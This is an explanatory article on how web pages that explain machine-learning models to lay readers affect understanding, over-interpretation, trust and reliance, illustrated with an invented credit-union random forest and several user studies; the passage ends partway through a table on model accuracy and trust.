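# Explanation pages for machine-learning models: how layers, examples, stated limits and links affect what lay readers understand and trust

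## What an explanation page is and who reads it

An explanation page is a standing document, usually a web page, that describes to people without technical training how a machine-learning model works as a whole. Banks, hospitals, employers and public bodies use such models to sort, score and predict, and some now have a legal duty to account for how they do it. A typical page has a plain description, a worked example, a list of advantages and disadvantages, and links to further detail.

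Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, traces the idea to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules and came with an "explanation facility" for their users. The research field that took up the problem for machine learning is called explainable AI, or XAI, a name that dates from 2004. Chromik notes that critics accuse XAI researchers of writing explanations for fellow specialists rather than for the people who use the systems.

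### What a trained model is

A trained model gets its rule from past cases, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Developers collect cases whose outcomes they know (the training data), and a learning procedure searches them for a rule that turns the facts of a case (the inputs) into a guess at the outcome (the prediction). The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably: the algorithm is the learning procedure, and the model is what the algorithm produces after training on a data set.

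In an invented example, a credit union (a savings and loan cooperative owned by its members) wants to know which loan applications are likely to end in default. Its records of 10,000 past loans include each borrower's income, existing debts and missed payments, the size of the loan, the branch that granted it, and whether the borrower repaid.

The simplest model it could train on these records is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that branches with each answer. To choose a question, the learning procedure tries different inputs and cut-off points and keeps the question that best separates repaid loans from defaults. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The best first question might be whether the borrower missed a payment in the previous year. Of the 10,000 loans, 1,500 have a yes, and 450 of those defaulted (30%). The other 8,500 have a no, and 340 of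 those defaulted (4%). Among the 1,500, the next question might be whether debt repayments take more than 40% of the borrower's income. That separates 400 loans with 240 defaults (60%) from 1,100 with 210 defaults (19%). If the tree stops there, it predicts "default" for a new applicant with a yes to both questions, because most past borrowers in that group defaulted, and "repay" for everyone else.

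A single tree is easy to read, but a slightly different set of past loans could have produced different questions. The credit union uses a remedy that Breiman described in *Random Forests* (2001), which is to grow many trees, add some randomness to each, and let them vote for the most popular answer. Usually, each tree gets its own random draw of the past loans and, at each question, a random few of the inputs to choose from. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the vote. The credit union's random forest has 500 trees. If 310 of them predict "default" for an application and 190 predict "repay", the credit union flags it for a loan officer, who reviews it and decides.

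There are two reasons to write a page about a rule built this way. First, a person can read one small tree from top to bottom but can't usefully read 500, so publishing the rule itself would explain very little. Second, the rule picks up any pattern that separates the past cases, whether or not the pattern makes sense. Chromik recounts an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell wolves from dogs in photographs. Its scores were promising, but it was separating pictures with snow in the background from pictures without. The credit union's forest could go wrong in the same way. If one branch office lent carelessly for a few years, its loans will show more defaults, and the trees may count that office against a creditworthy person who applies there today.

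### Three kinds of lay reader

A lay reader is someone with no training in machine learning who uses a model or is affected by it. Lay readers are often experts in another field. Chromik, drawing on earlier classifications, separates people who make decisions with a model's help, such as physicians, judges and loan officers, from the people those decisions are about, such as patients, defendants and loan applicants.

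The credit union's loan officer knows lending well and has to answer for the decision. The officer needs an explanation that helps them judge when to take the model's flag seriously, which requires understanding both individual predictions and the model's general strengths and limits. The applicant is concerned with a single decision and wants to know the reason for it, whether it rests on an error, and what would change it.

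A third kind of reader is a curious member of the public with no decision pending. It is unclear how many such readers exist. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers spent about a month discussing algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing with 36 people, 32 of whom finished. Participants expected to look up information about an algorithm only if they personally had a problem with it. They still wanted all of it published somewhere, and they expected journalists and researchers to examine it on their behalf. The sample was small, and people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, but this prediction is fairly believable because it is unflattering. Most readers of the credit union's page will probably come because they have a job to do or a grievance.

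The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which UK public bodies fill in to describe their algorithmic tools, has a short tier in simple language for the general public and a longer one for journalists, academic researchers and civil society. The government has since extended the duty to use it (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

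Different readers can need different things from the same evidence. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) gives a medical example: a clinician wants to inspect how much each input contributed to a prediction, while the patient needs an accessible account that does not cause alarm. But readers also share some needs. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), reviewing earlier user research, reports that users put understanding a model's inputs ahead of understanding its internal workings. They want to know how an input relates to the outcome, how it is measured, and what range of values it can take. On the credit union's page, then, a sentence on what counts as a missed payment may matter more to most readers than a paragraph on how the model combines the votes of its decision trees.

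### What the page is not

Researchers distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local explanations, which give the reasons for one output. An explanation page is a global explanation. The credit union's local explanation would be a letter telling one applicant that their application was flagged mainly because of two missed payments, and that without them only 180 of the 500 trees would have predicted default.

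European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile operator after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could help to show how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. A general page cannot meet this standard alone, because it contains nothing about the individual customer. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems to a clear and meaningful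 explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where no other EU law already provides for one.

The page also differs from a user manual, which the AI Act calls "instructions for use". The company that supplies a system gives the manual to the organisation that will use it, so that the organisation can operate the system correctly. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists the manual's minimum contents, including the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, arrangements for human oversight, and maintenance. If the credit union had bought its forest from a vendor, its staff would use such a manual, but an applicant would probably never see it.

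A full technical report is more detailed. The Act requires one for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires it to cover the design choices and the reasons behind them, the origin and cleaning of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists systems that evaluate credit ratings as high-risk, so these rules cover credit scoring. After amendments in 2026, the rules for this group apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Shorter standard formats include the model card, which describes a model's purpose, performance and limits.

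Lay readers may not want a global explanation at all. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) assigns global methods to developers and validators, who care about general behaviour, and local methods to operators and the people the decisions concern. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) cites research in which users found local explanations more intuitive because they connect to a personal outcome. On this view, the credit union should write good letters instead of an explanation page.

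*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved users' understanding in some studies and only added to their workload in others. The survey suggests that the difference depends on the task. Global explanations helped when people had to judge a forecast from columns of data, such as the risk that an offender will reoffend, but not when they could check the answer by reading a text. Lending belongs with the forecasting tasks, since nobody can tell from an application form whether the applicant will default. However, the survey draws this lesson mainly for experts who make predictions with a system's help, so it supports the loan officer's use of the page better than the applicant's.

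A letter about one decision also has no room for some information. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most explanation methods cover a model's outputs and neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. An applicant whose letter mentions two missed payments doesn't learn from it how old the 10,000 loans are or how often the flag is wrong. Local explanations can also differ between near-identical cases, which is confusing for two neighbours who compare letters. A page that is the same for everyone gives them a stable reference to check their letters against.

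### The four parts, and the credit union's page

Each part of an explanation page has its own job. The credit union's version, in outline, might look like this.

| Part | What it is meant to do | On the credit union's page |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | Give a rough but correct picture of how inputs become a prediction | "Our model is a set of 500 decision trees, built from 10,000 past loans. Each tree votes 'repay' or 'default'. If more than half vote 'default', a loan officer takes a closer look." |
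| Worked example | Let the reader follow the procedure on one case | A passenger from the *Titanic* goes through three small trees, which vote on whether that passenger survived |
| Advantages and disadvantages | Show where the prediction deserves weight and where it does not | For: one odd tree rarely changes the result. Against: nobody can read all 500 trees, and past loans may be a poor guide to future ones |
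| Optional links | Serve readers who want more without slowing down the rest | What each input means, how the credit union tested the model, how to ask for a review |

The *Titanic* passenger list, a common teaching example in machine learning, suits the purpose. As in the loan problem, there are a few facts about each person (here age, sex and ticket class) and a yes-or-no outcome. Most readers already know the story, and the credit union can print a whole case without exposing any member's finances.

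### Why organisations publish such pages

One motive for explaining a model is to encourage people to use it. Paterakis and colleagues describe opacity as a barrier to the wider use of AI, especially in regulated and high-stakes fields. A loan officer who cannot understand a model's flags, for example, may ignore them. Another motive is accountability. BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to detect mistakes, recognise unfair treatment and seek redress. It wants companies to provide them without being asked. A third motive is legal compliance, since some places require something very close to an explanation page. California's rules on automated decision-making, as the National Law Review summarises them, require companies to give people a plain-language notice of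 a system's purpose, scope and possible effects before using it.

These motives can conflict, especially when the model is bad. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) examined how non-experts read charts that explain the outputs of biased models, and found that readers who understood more trusted less. That result is good for accountability, but it gives a manager who hoped the page would win people over a reason to publish a vaguer one. If the credit union discovers that its forest penalises applicants from one branch, including this in the list of disadvantages will lower members' confidence somewhat, so the credit union will be tempted to leave it out. Chromik warns that providers can deceive readers with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but little of the content.

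Some reasons for withholding information are better. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication would endanger safety, damage someone's commercial interests or help people manipulate a process. If the credit union's page disclosed that the model ignores missed payments older than twelve months, some applicants would delay applying until theirs no longer counted. A vendor might object that the details are its trade secret. In the Austrian case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company relying on secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled that national law may not, as a general rule, deny customers access because trade secrets are involved.

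## What readers understand and what they only think they understand

Even if the credit union publishes its page in full, it still doesn't know whether readers will understand the model. Asking them is unreliable, because people judge their own understanding badly. Researchers therefore distinguish comprehension, which is how well readers answer questions about the model that have right answers, from perceived understanding, which is how well readers say they understand it.

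### How researchers measure understanding

The simplest measure of comprehension is a quiz. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants worked with charts of how each input pushed a model's predictions up or down, then answered five-option questions about what the model does and what the charts show. Guessing would score 20% on average, so a score of 30% shows little understanding. A quiz also misses whatever its writer didn't think to ask. If the questions stay close to the text, a reader can score a point by finding the sentence about 500 trees without understanding what the trees' voting does.

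In the same experiment, the researchers also tested whether participants could tell where a model goes wrong, which was a harder question. They gave participants a model built from only part of the data and asked which one of six ranges of an input had large errors. The right answers came from comparing this model with one built from all the data, so general knowledge of the subject was little help. Where the model goes wrong may be the most useful thing for the credit union's loan officer to know, since the officer has to decide when to doubt a flag.

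A third measure is whether readers can predict what the model will output for a new case. The credit union could describe an applicant with two missed payments and heavy debts and ask whether the model would flag the application. But a loan officer who had never opened the page would also say yes, because missed payments are a bad sign to any lender. One way around this is to ask readers for their own judgment as well as their prediction of the model's. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated both a house's true value and the AI's prediction, which makes it easier to tell knowledge of the model from knowledge of the market.

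Correct predictions can also rest on a wrong idea of how something works. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, recall that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was most probable, but his explanation would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. Conversely, a reader may understand the credit union's forest quite well and still predict its votes badly, because nobody can run 500 trees in their head.

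Researchers can also show people explanations of two models and ask which will do better on new cases. The credit union might describe one forest that relies mostly on missed payments and debts and another that relies mostly on which branch granted the loan. A reader who picks the first has probably understood something important. But about half of the readers who guess will also pick it, and some will choose it for a bad reason, such as its shorter description. The credit union would also have to build a second, worse model just for the test.

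Perceived understanding is much easier to measure than actual understanding. Readers rate statements such as "this explanation is easy to understand" from 1 to 7. Their ratings show whether they will tolerate the page, but not whether they have understood it correctly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated closely with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy at the task. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested people who had neither machine-learning training nor knowledge of the subject, and included placebic explanations that mostly restated facts from the instructions. It concludes that researchers should not rely on ratings without an objective measure. It also points to evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, so the loan officer's rating of the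 page is probably more informative than the applicant's.

Readers can also rate the same kind of explanation differently. In a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand because they gave no reasoning for the rules. The credit union would learn very little about what to rewrite from an average of those opinions.

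### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand the way something works until they have to explain it, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught participants a seven-point scale from shallow to deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants used the scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations. The effect is weaker for facts, such as capital cities, and for procedures, such as cooking pasta.

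One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another likely cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The loan page could lead to both mistakes. A member who has read that 500 trees vote can name the parts, and an officer who knows what to do with a flag can use the system, but neither can say why a particular application got 310 votes for default. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a related illusion, in which people admit that they don't understand something but assume that the best experts do. Members may well believe that someone at the credit union has read all the trees.

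Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of a model's outputs produce the illusion. Their set-up was close to the credit union's. Participants played private lenders on a website, where a random forest of 100 trees used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests in which the colour of each cell showed how far that fact pushed the prediction above or below 32%, the share of requests in the data that defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Each explanation was local, so participants had to build a general picture of the model from individual cases.

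Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did the study alone online. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, after writing 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves, after an eight-question test, and after seeing their scores. The online group also rated their understanding at the start, when they had seen only the predictions.

| Average rating of own understanding (1–7) | With a moderator | Alone online |
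|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their marks | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding. The average participant gave a rating slightly above 4, which the scale defined as understanding how important each input is relative to the others. In the eight-question test, participants had to place six borrowers in the right 20-point band of predicted risk and twice pick the riskiest or safest of three. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

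Writing an explanation led the moderated group to lower their ratings of their own understanding, as it had in the original experiments. It hardly affected the online group, who worked alone and lowered their ratings only when they saw their marks. The online group had also spent less time exploring the table, 3.8 minutes against 9.8. An applicant who reads the loan page on a phone is more like the online group, so inviting readers to "explain this in your own words" would probably do little. A short quiz that shows the right answers is more likely to help.

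The fall in ratings is partly a reaction to a hard test. Participants were usually off by only about one band, which was better than chance, so they had learned something. The experiment also had no comparison group that rated itself repeatedly without a test. But the ratings fell only after participants had tried to use what they knew, which a normal reader of an explanation page never does.

### Over-interpretation

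The illusion of explanatory depth concerns how much readers think they know. Readers can also form specific false beliefs, even when every sentence on the page is true. Over-interpretation means drawing conclusions that an explanation does not support.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ran an experiment to measure the gap between what readers understand and what they think they understand. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, and told them about a home health system that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the other half saw explanations of a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. Both models were simple enough for the researchers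 to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding came from how people read them.

Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. After each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other was relevant, but the explanation left it open, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, one chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. Participants could tell from it whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the chart didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

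| Explanation | What it showed | Tempting conclusion | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions | How the prediction changes with two of the patient's measurements | These two matter most | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | How much the model relies on each measurement | Raising a measurement raises the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the prediction | The measurements to change matter most | 53% | 39% |
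| The model itself | The whole tree or formula | The tree's first question is about the most important measurement | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the paper's regression estimates. Guessing among three possible answers would give 33% correct, so on three of the four explanations people did worse than chance on the open statements. They had drawn conclusions that the explanations could not support, rather than simply failing to understand. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

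Participants who answered the open statements wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly, and the difference was significant for the importance chart and for the model itself. Participants rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest to understand, but misread those two the most. People who scored high on the stated information did about as badly on the rest as people who scored low. Participants noticed the limits of the explanations less often for the decision tree than for the formula. The researchers suggest that people read more into a model when it looks easy, which is a concern for a page built around trees and votes.

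Participants may have made some of these errors by answering from general knowledge, without misreading the chart. Someone who had heard that excess weight contributes to diabetes, for example, could reasonably guess that the model treats it that way. People also tend to assume that a test question has an answer. Both habits would lower the scores, and each open statement appeared only once per explanation, so the exact percentages depend on the wording. But readers of a real page also fill gaps with general knowledge. If the model has learned something odd, their guess will be wrong and they won't be able to tell from the page.

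### A quiz for the loan page

The credit union can use this design for a quiz on its page. The quiz might look like this, with two questions of each kind and "You can't tell from the page" as an option in every question.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 260 of the 500 trees vote "default" on an application. What happens next? | A loan officer takes a closer look |
| One tree has learned an odd rule and votes "default" on almost everyone. Will that change most results? | No |
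| 310 of the 500 trees vote "default" on an application. Does the applicant have a 62% chance of defaulting? | You can't tell from the page |
| Would an applicant get fewer "default" votes by paying off a credit card first? | You can't tell from the page |

Suppose a member reads the page carefully. She gets the first question right because 260 is more than half, and the second because the list of advantages covers it. On the third she divides 310 by 500, gets 62%, and answers yes. Her arithmetic is correct, but 62% is a share of votes, not a probability. In the single tree from the first section, the group with two missed-payment and debt warnings had a 60% default rate, and the tree voted "default" for everyone in it. If all 500 trees placed an applicant in a group like that, the vote would be unanimous even though the risk was about 60%. On the fourth question she answers yes because less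 debt sounds safer. She may be right, but the trees were trained on 10,000 particular loans. If the borrowers with no card debt in those records were mostly people with no credit history, paying off the card could lead more trees to vote "default".

She scores two out of two on the first pair of questions and zero on the second. If the credit union had used an ordinary comprehension quiz, which would include only the first pair, it would have reported a perfect score. Yet she might tell a friend whose application got 310 votes that his chance of defaulting is 62%.

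### Whether conversation can correct these readings

Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that designers could pair explanations so that each fills the other's gaps. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested this idea, again with credit as the subject. The researchers first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about Alex, an invented applicant for a higher credit-card limit whom a model had scored at 31. The participants saw three local explanations, one at a time: a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the score, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if only one fact changed. After each explanation, the researchers asked which facts had the biggest impact, whether a given fact had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what Alex could do to reach 50. No single explanation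 could answer all four questions.

All nine interviewees used the shape of the curves to rank the facts by importance. This is a mistake, because a steep curve shows what would happen if a fact changed, while the fact's current value may be average and contribute almost nothing. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because readers can't see their limits without knowing the hidden details of how they were built.

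Showing all three explanations together didn't solve the problem. People stuck to the one they liked and took any agreement from the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people that their earlier reading was wrong. The researchers connect this to studies of how people give up misconceptions, which found that correct information alone often fails to replace a wrong belief and works better when someone points out the conflict and explains it.

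Their Explanation Navigator is a chatbot built to do that. It works out what the user wants to know and compares this with a stored description of what the explanation on the screen can show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why, then presents an explanation that can.

The researchers then tested it online with 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI. Each participant saw either the bar chart or the curves. One group got only the explanation with a short note about it. A second used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Then everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot.

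| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, questions it answers | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Bar chart, questions it leaves open | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, questions they leave open | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large gains. Stating the limits helped, but people who were also told where to find the answer did much better, perhaps because they no longer needed to get it from the wrong explanation.

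The full Navigator raised scores on the questions that the explanation did answer, including by 13.4 points for the curves. Those scores would have fallen if the chatbot had simply taught people to tick "cannot tell from this explanation" every time. That was the right answer to six of the ten questions, and participants had plenty of practice at hearing it, because more than three quarters of the questions they typed went beyond the explanation in front of them. The comparison has other weaknesses. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the whole study and the others about 10, and the test came straight after the conversation. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that one wouldn't be enough comes from the nine interviews.

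Readers' ratings were a poor guide to what they understood. Scores on the open questions more than doubled with the full Navigator, yet participants did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. People who used the chatbot that only stated limits rated the bar chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot, although both groups saw the same chart. A manager who relied on these ratings might well cut the sentences that were correcting readers' misunderstandings.

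Both explanations in this experiment were local, so the results may not fully carry over to a page about the whole model. The credit union can still use the principle without building a chatbot. Next to the rule about votes, it could write that the number of votes is not the chance of default, and give the share of past applications with more than 300 votes that did default. It can't list everything the page leaves open, as Xuan and colleagues pointed out in 2023, but members' questions would show which gaps to deal with first.

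### Who understands more

In the 2023 experiment, participants with more education scored modestly higher. Each step up a five-level scale, from no high-school diploma to a graduate degree, was associated with about a third of a point more out of eight, or roughly 1.3 points across the whole scale. More educated participants did better on the open statements as well as the stated ones. Cheng and colleagues' 2019 experiment on university admissions also found that education affects how well people understand an algorithm.

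Technical training had a narrower effect. Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 2.74 correct answers on the four stated questions, compared with 2.46 for the rest, but they were not reliably better at noticing what an explanation left open. Some other results are hard to explain. People who were better at reading graphs scored slightly lower on the stated questions, and among those with a technical background, scores fell as education rose. These patterns may be due to chance in one sample of 200 people, so the credit union shouldn't design its page around them.

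The evidence on numeracy (skill with numbers) is thin. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) studied 38 people who tried software that builds models automatically. It combined their scores on two numeracy tests with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people override a quick wrong answer. People with higher combined scores said they could make more sense of the software's results, but no trait predicted whether people felt able to explain how the software had produced them. The sample was small and well educated, and participants rated their own understanding, so the study doesn't show whether those with higher scores understood the results correctly.

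Thinking style may also affect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* links the strength of the illusion to differences in memory performance. Chromik and colleagues attribute the gap between their two groups to effort, arguing that people reasoned slowly and noticed the holes in their understanding when a moderator was watching, while the online group relied on quick impressions. That is plausible, but the groups were also recruited differently, the first from a university mailing list and the second from a paid crowd-work site.

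Expertise in machine learning doesn't remove the problem. Both Chromik and colleagues and the 2026 Navigator paper cite research in which data scientists misused tools for explaining models, often because they took the charts at face value. The loan officer's expertise is in lending, and it could get in the way of understanding the page. Chromik and colleagues asked six participants to think aloud, and some assumed that each fact would push the risk steadily in one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. An officer with twenty years' experience has stronger expectations than those participants about how more dependants or more debt should affect risk. The researchers warn that risk managers may reason very differently from their participants, so the credit union would have to try the quiz on its own officers.

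## Trust and reliance, and whether understanding leads to them

Suppose the credit union improves its page until most members and loan officers pass the quiz. Evidence supports only parts of the usual hope that officers who understand the model will trust it, and that officers who trust it will make better decisions. To see which parts, we need to distinguish how people feel about a model from what they do with it.

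### Trust, reliance and how to count them

Trust is an attitude, the reader's belief that they can depend on the model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, whether a person follows the model's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain why one doesn't guarantee the other. A person may trust a system a lot without ever examining its advice, and a person who distrusts a system may still have to use it. A loan officer who must write a justification every time they overrule the model will probably follow it often, whatever they think of it.

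Philosophers such as Annette Baier, Karen Jones and Richard Holton have a stricter idea of trust, and have tried to say what it adds to reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but few would say they trust it. *Contextual Trust* (2023) proposes that to trust something is to involve it in a project of one's own, so that its failure damages one's ability to act. On that account, a loan officer could trust a model in the full sense. Questionnaires don't measure this stricter kind of trust, so in most experiments "trust" means only the attitude people report.

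Reliance can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own fraction:

- Over-reliance = wrong outputs that people follow ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs that people reject ÷ all right outputs

To measure trust and reliance, the credit union could pick 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows and show loan officers the model's output, "repay" or "default", for each. In this invented test, the model is right on 80 of them. One group of officers decides without seeing the explanation page, and a similar group decides after reading it. The second group gives higher trust ratings.

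| | Without the page | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Under-reliance | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Over-reliance | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

With two possible answers, an officer decides correctly either by following a right output or by rejecting a wrong one. Correct decisions rose from 70 to 76 with the page, which suggests that it helped, but officers would have reached 80 by following the model every time.

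The officers improved because they followed the model more often and the model is usually right. But they became worse at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. With the page, they followed 90% of the right outputs, up from 75%, and 80% of the wrong ones, up from 50%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to 10.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. Suppose officers followed right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, but the model was right about only 60 of the 100 applications. Without the page they would make 45 + 20 = 65 correct decisions, and with it 54 + 8 = 62. The page makes officers 15 percentage points more likely to follow a right output and 30 points more likely to follow a wrong one, so it helps only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

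Whether the page helps also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the original case, officers with the page accept 12 more right outputs but catch 6 fewer wrong ones. If following a wrong output costs the credit union more than twice as much as rejecting a right one, it would be better off without the page, even though its officers make more correct decisions with it.

One weakness of these counts is that an officer who agrees with the model might have reached the same decision alone. Researchers often deal with this by asking participants to decide first, then showing them the model's output and letting them change their decision. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

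### The usual argument for explanation pages

The manager hopes that explanation pages help readers understand the model, that readers who understand it trust it more, and that people who trust it make better decisions. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives a more careful account. In it, a system gives its users cues about how it performs, how it works and what it is for. Users interpret these cues and build a mental picture of the system, which shapes their attitudes, and their attitudes shape their behaviour.

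The careful version is more modest than the manager's. Its goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how dependable the system is, so a good page about a bad model should make people trust the model less. According to the paper, users who know little about a system fall back on general beliefs about machines, and trust is only one of the attitudes that affect what they do. The paper presents all this as a theory for others to test, and cites research that found fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies involved any users.

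There is fairly good evidence that explanations help people understand, provided that the thing to understand is small. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Each version of the model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and either showed or hid the weight of each fact. All versions made essentially the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from what people saw. People who saw two facts and their weights were better at working out what the model would predict.

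Readers can learn something true about a model from an explanation, although the credit union's forest has 500 trees and no short list of weights, and people over-interpret even simple explanations. The best evidence that explanations can still inform readers is the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that made such misreadings much less common. Claims about how that understanding affects trust and reliance are more doubtful.

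### Whether understanding raises trust

In the most recent direct test, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026), 128 people recruited online saw seven charts that explain a model's behaviour, on subjects including credit risk and heart attacks. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The order was reversed in half of the design. After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

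The written explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to split the rise in trust into the part that ran through perceived understanding and the part that didn't. Each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.68 points more trust. Multiplying that by the 0.35-point rise in perceived understanding gives 0.24, nearly all of the total rise in trust of about 0.26. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

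This supports the manager's theory less strongly than it seems to, because the experiment had no quiz. Participants only rated their own understanding, which people often overestimate. Truss and colleagues accept that the explanations may have produced real understanding or only the illusion of it. They also note that the analysis can't establish cause, because they measured perceived understanding without changing it separately. Someone who simply liked the text may have given higher scores on both ratings.

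The explanations also described the charts' benefits, because the researchers had instructed the language model to finish with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart used to spot faulty circuit boards, the model wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Readers who are told that a tool works have good reason to trust it more, even if they don't understand it. The participants were also less naive than the typical loan applicant, since 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly.

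In an earlier experiment, accuracy affected trust much more than explanation did. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to help a company find offensive tweets, and 286 gave usable answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with a program's label beside each one. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the program's label, some saw four random words presented in the same way, and others saw no explanation.

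The researchers measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They also measured how often people switched from a correct label to the program's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so. This is close to a measure of over-reliance.

| Program's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Right labels abandoned for the program's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
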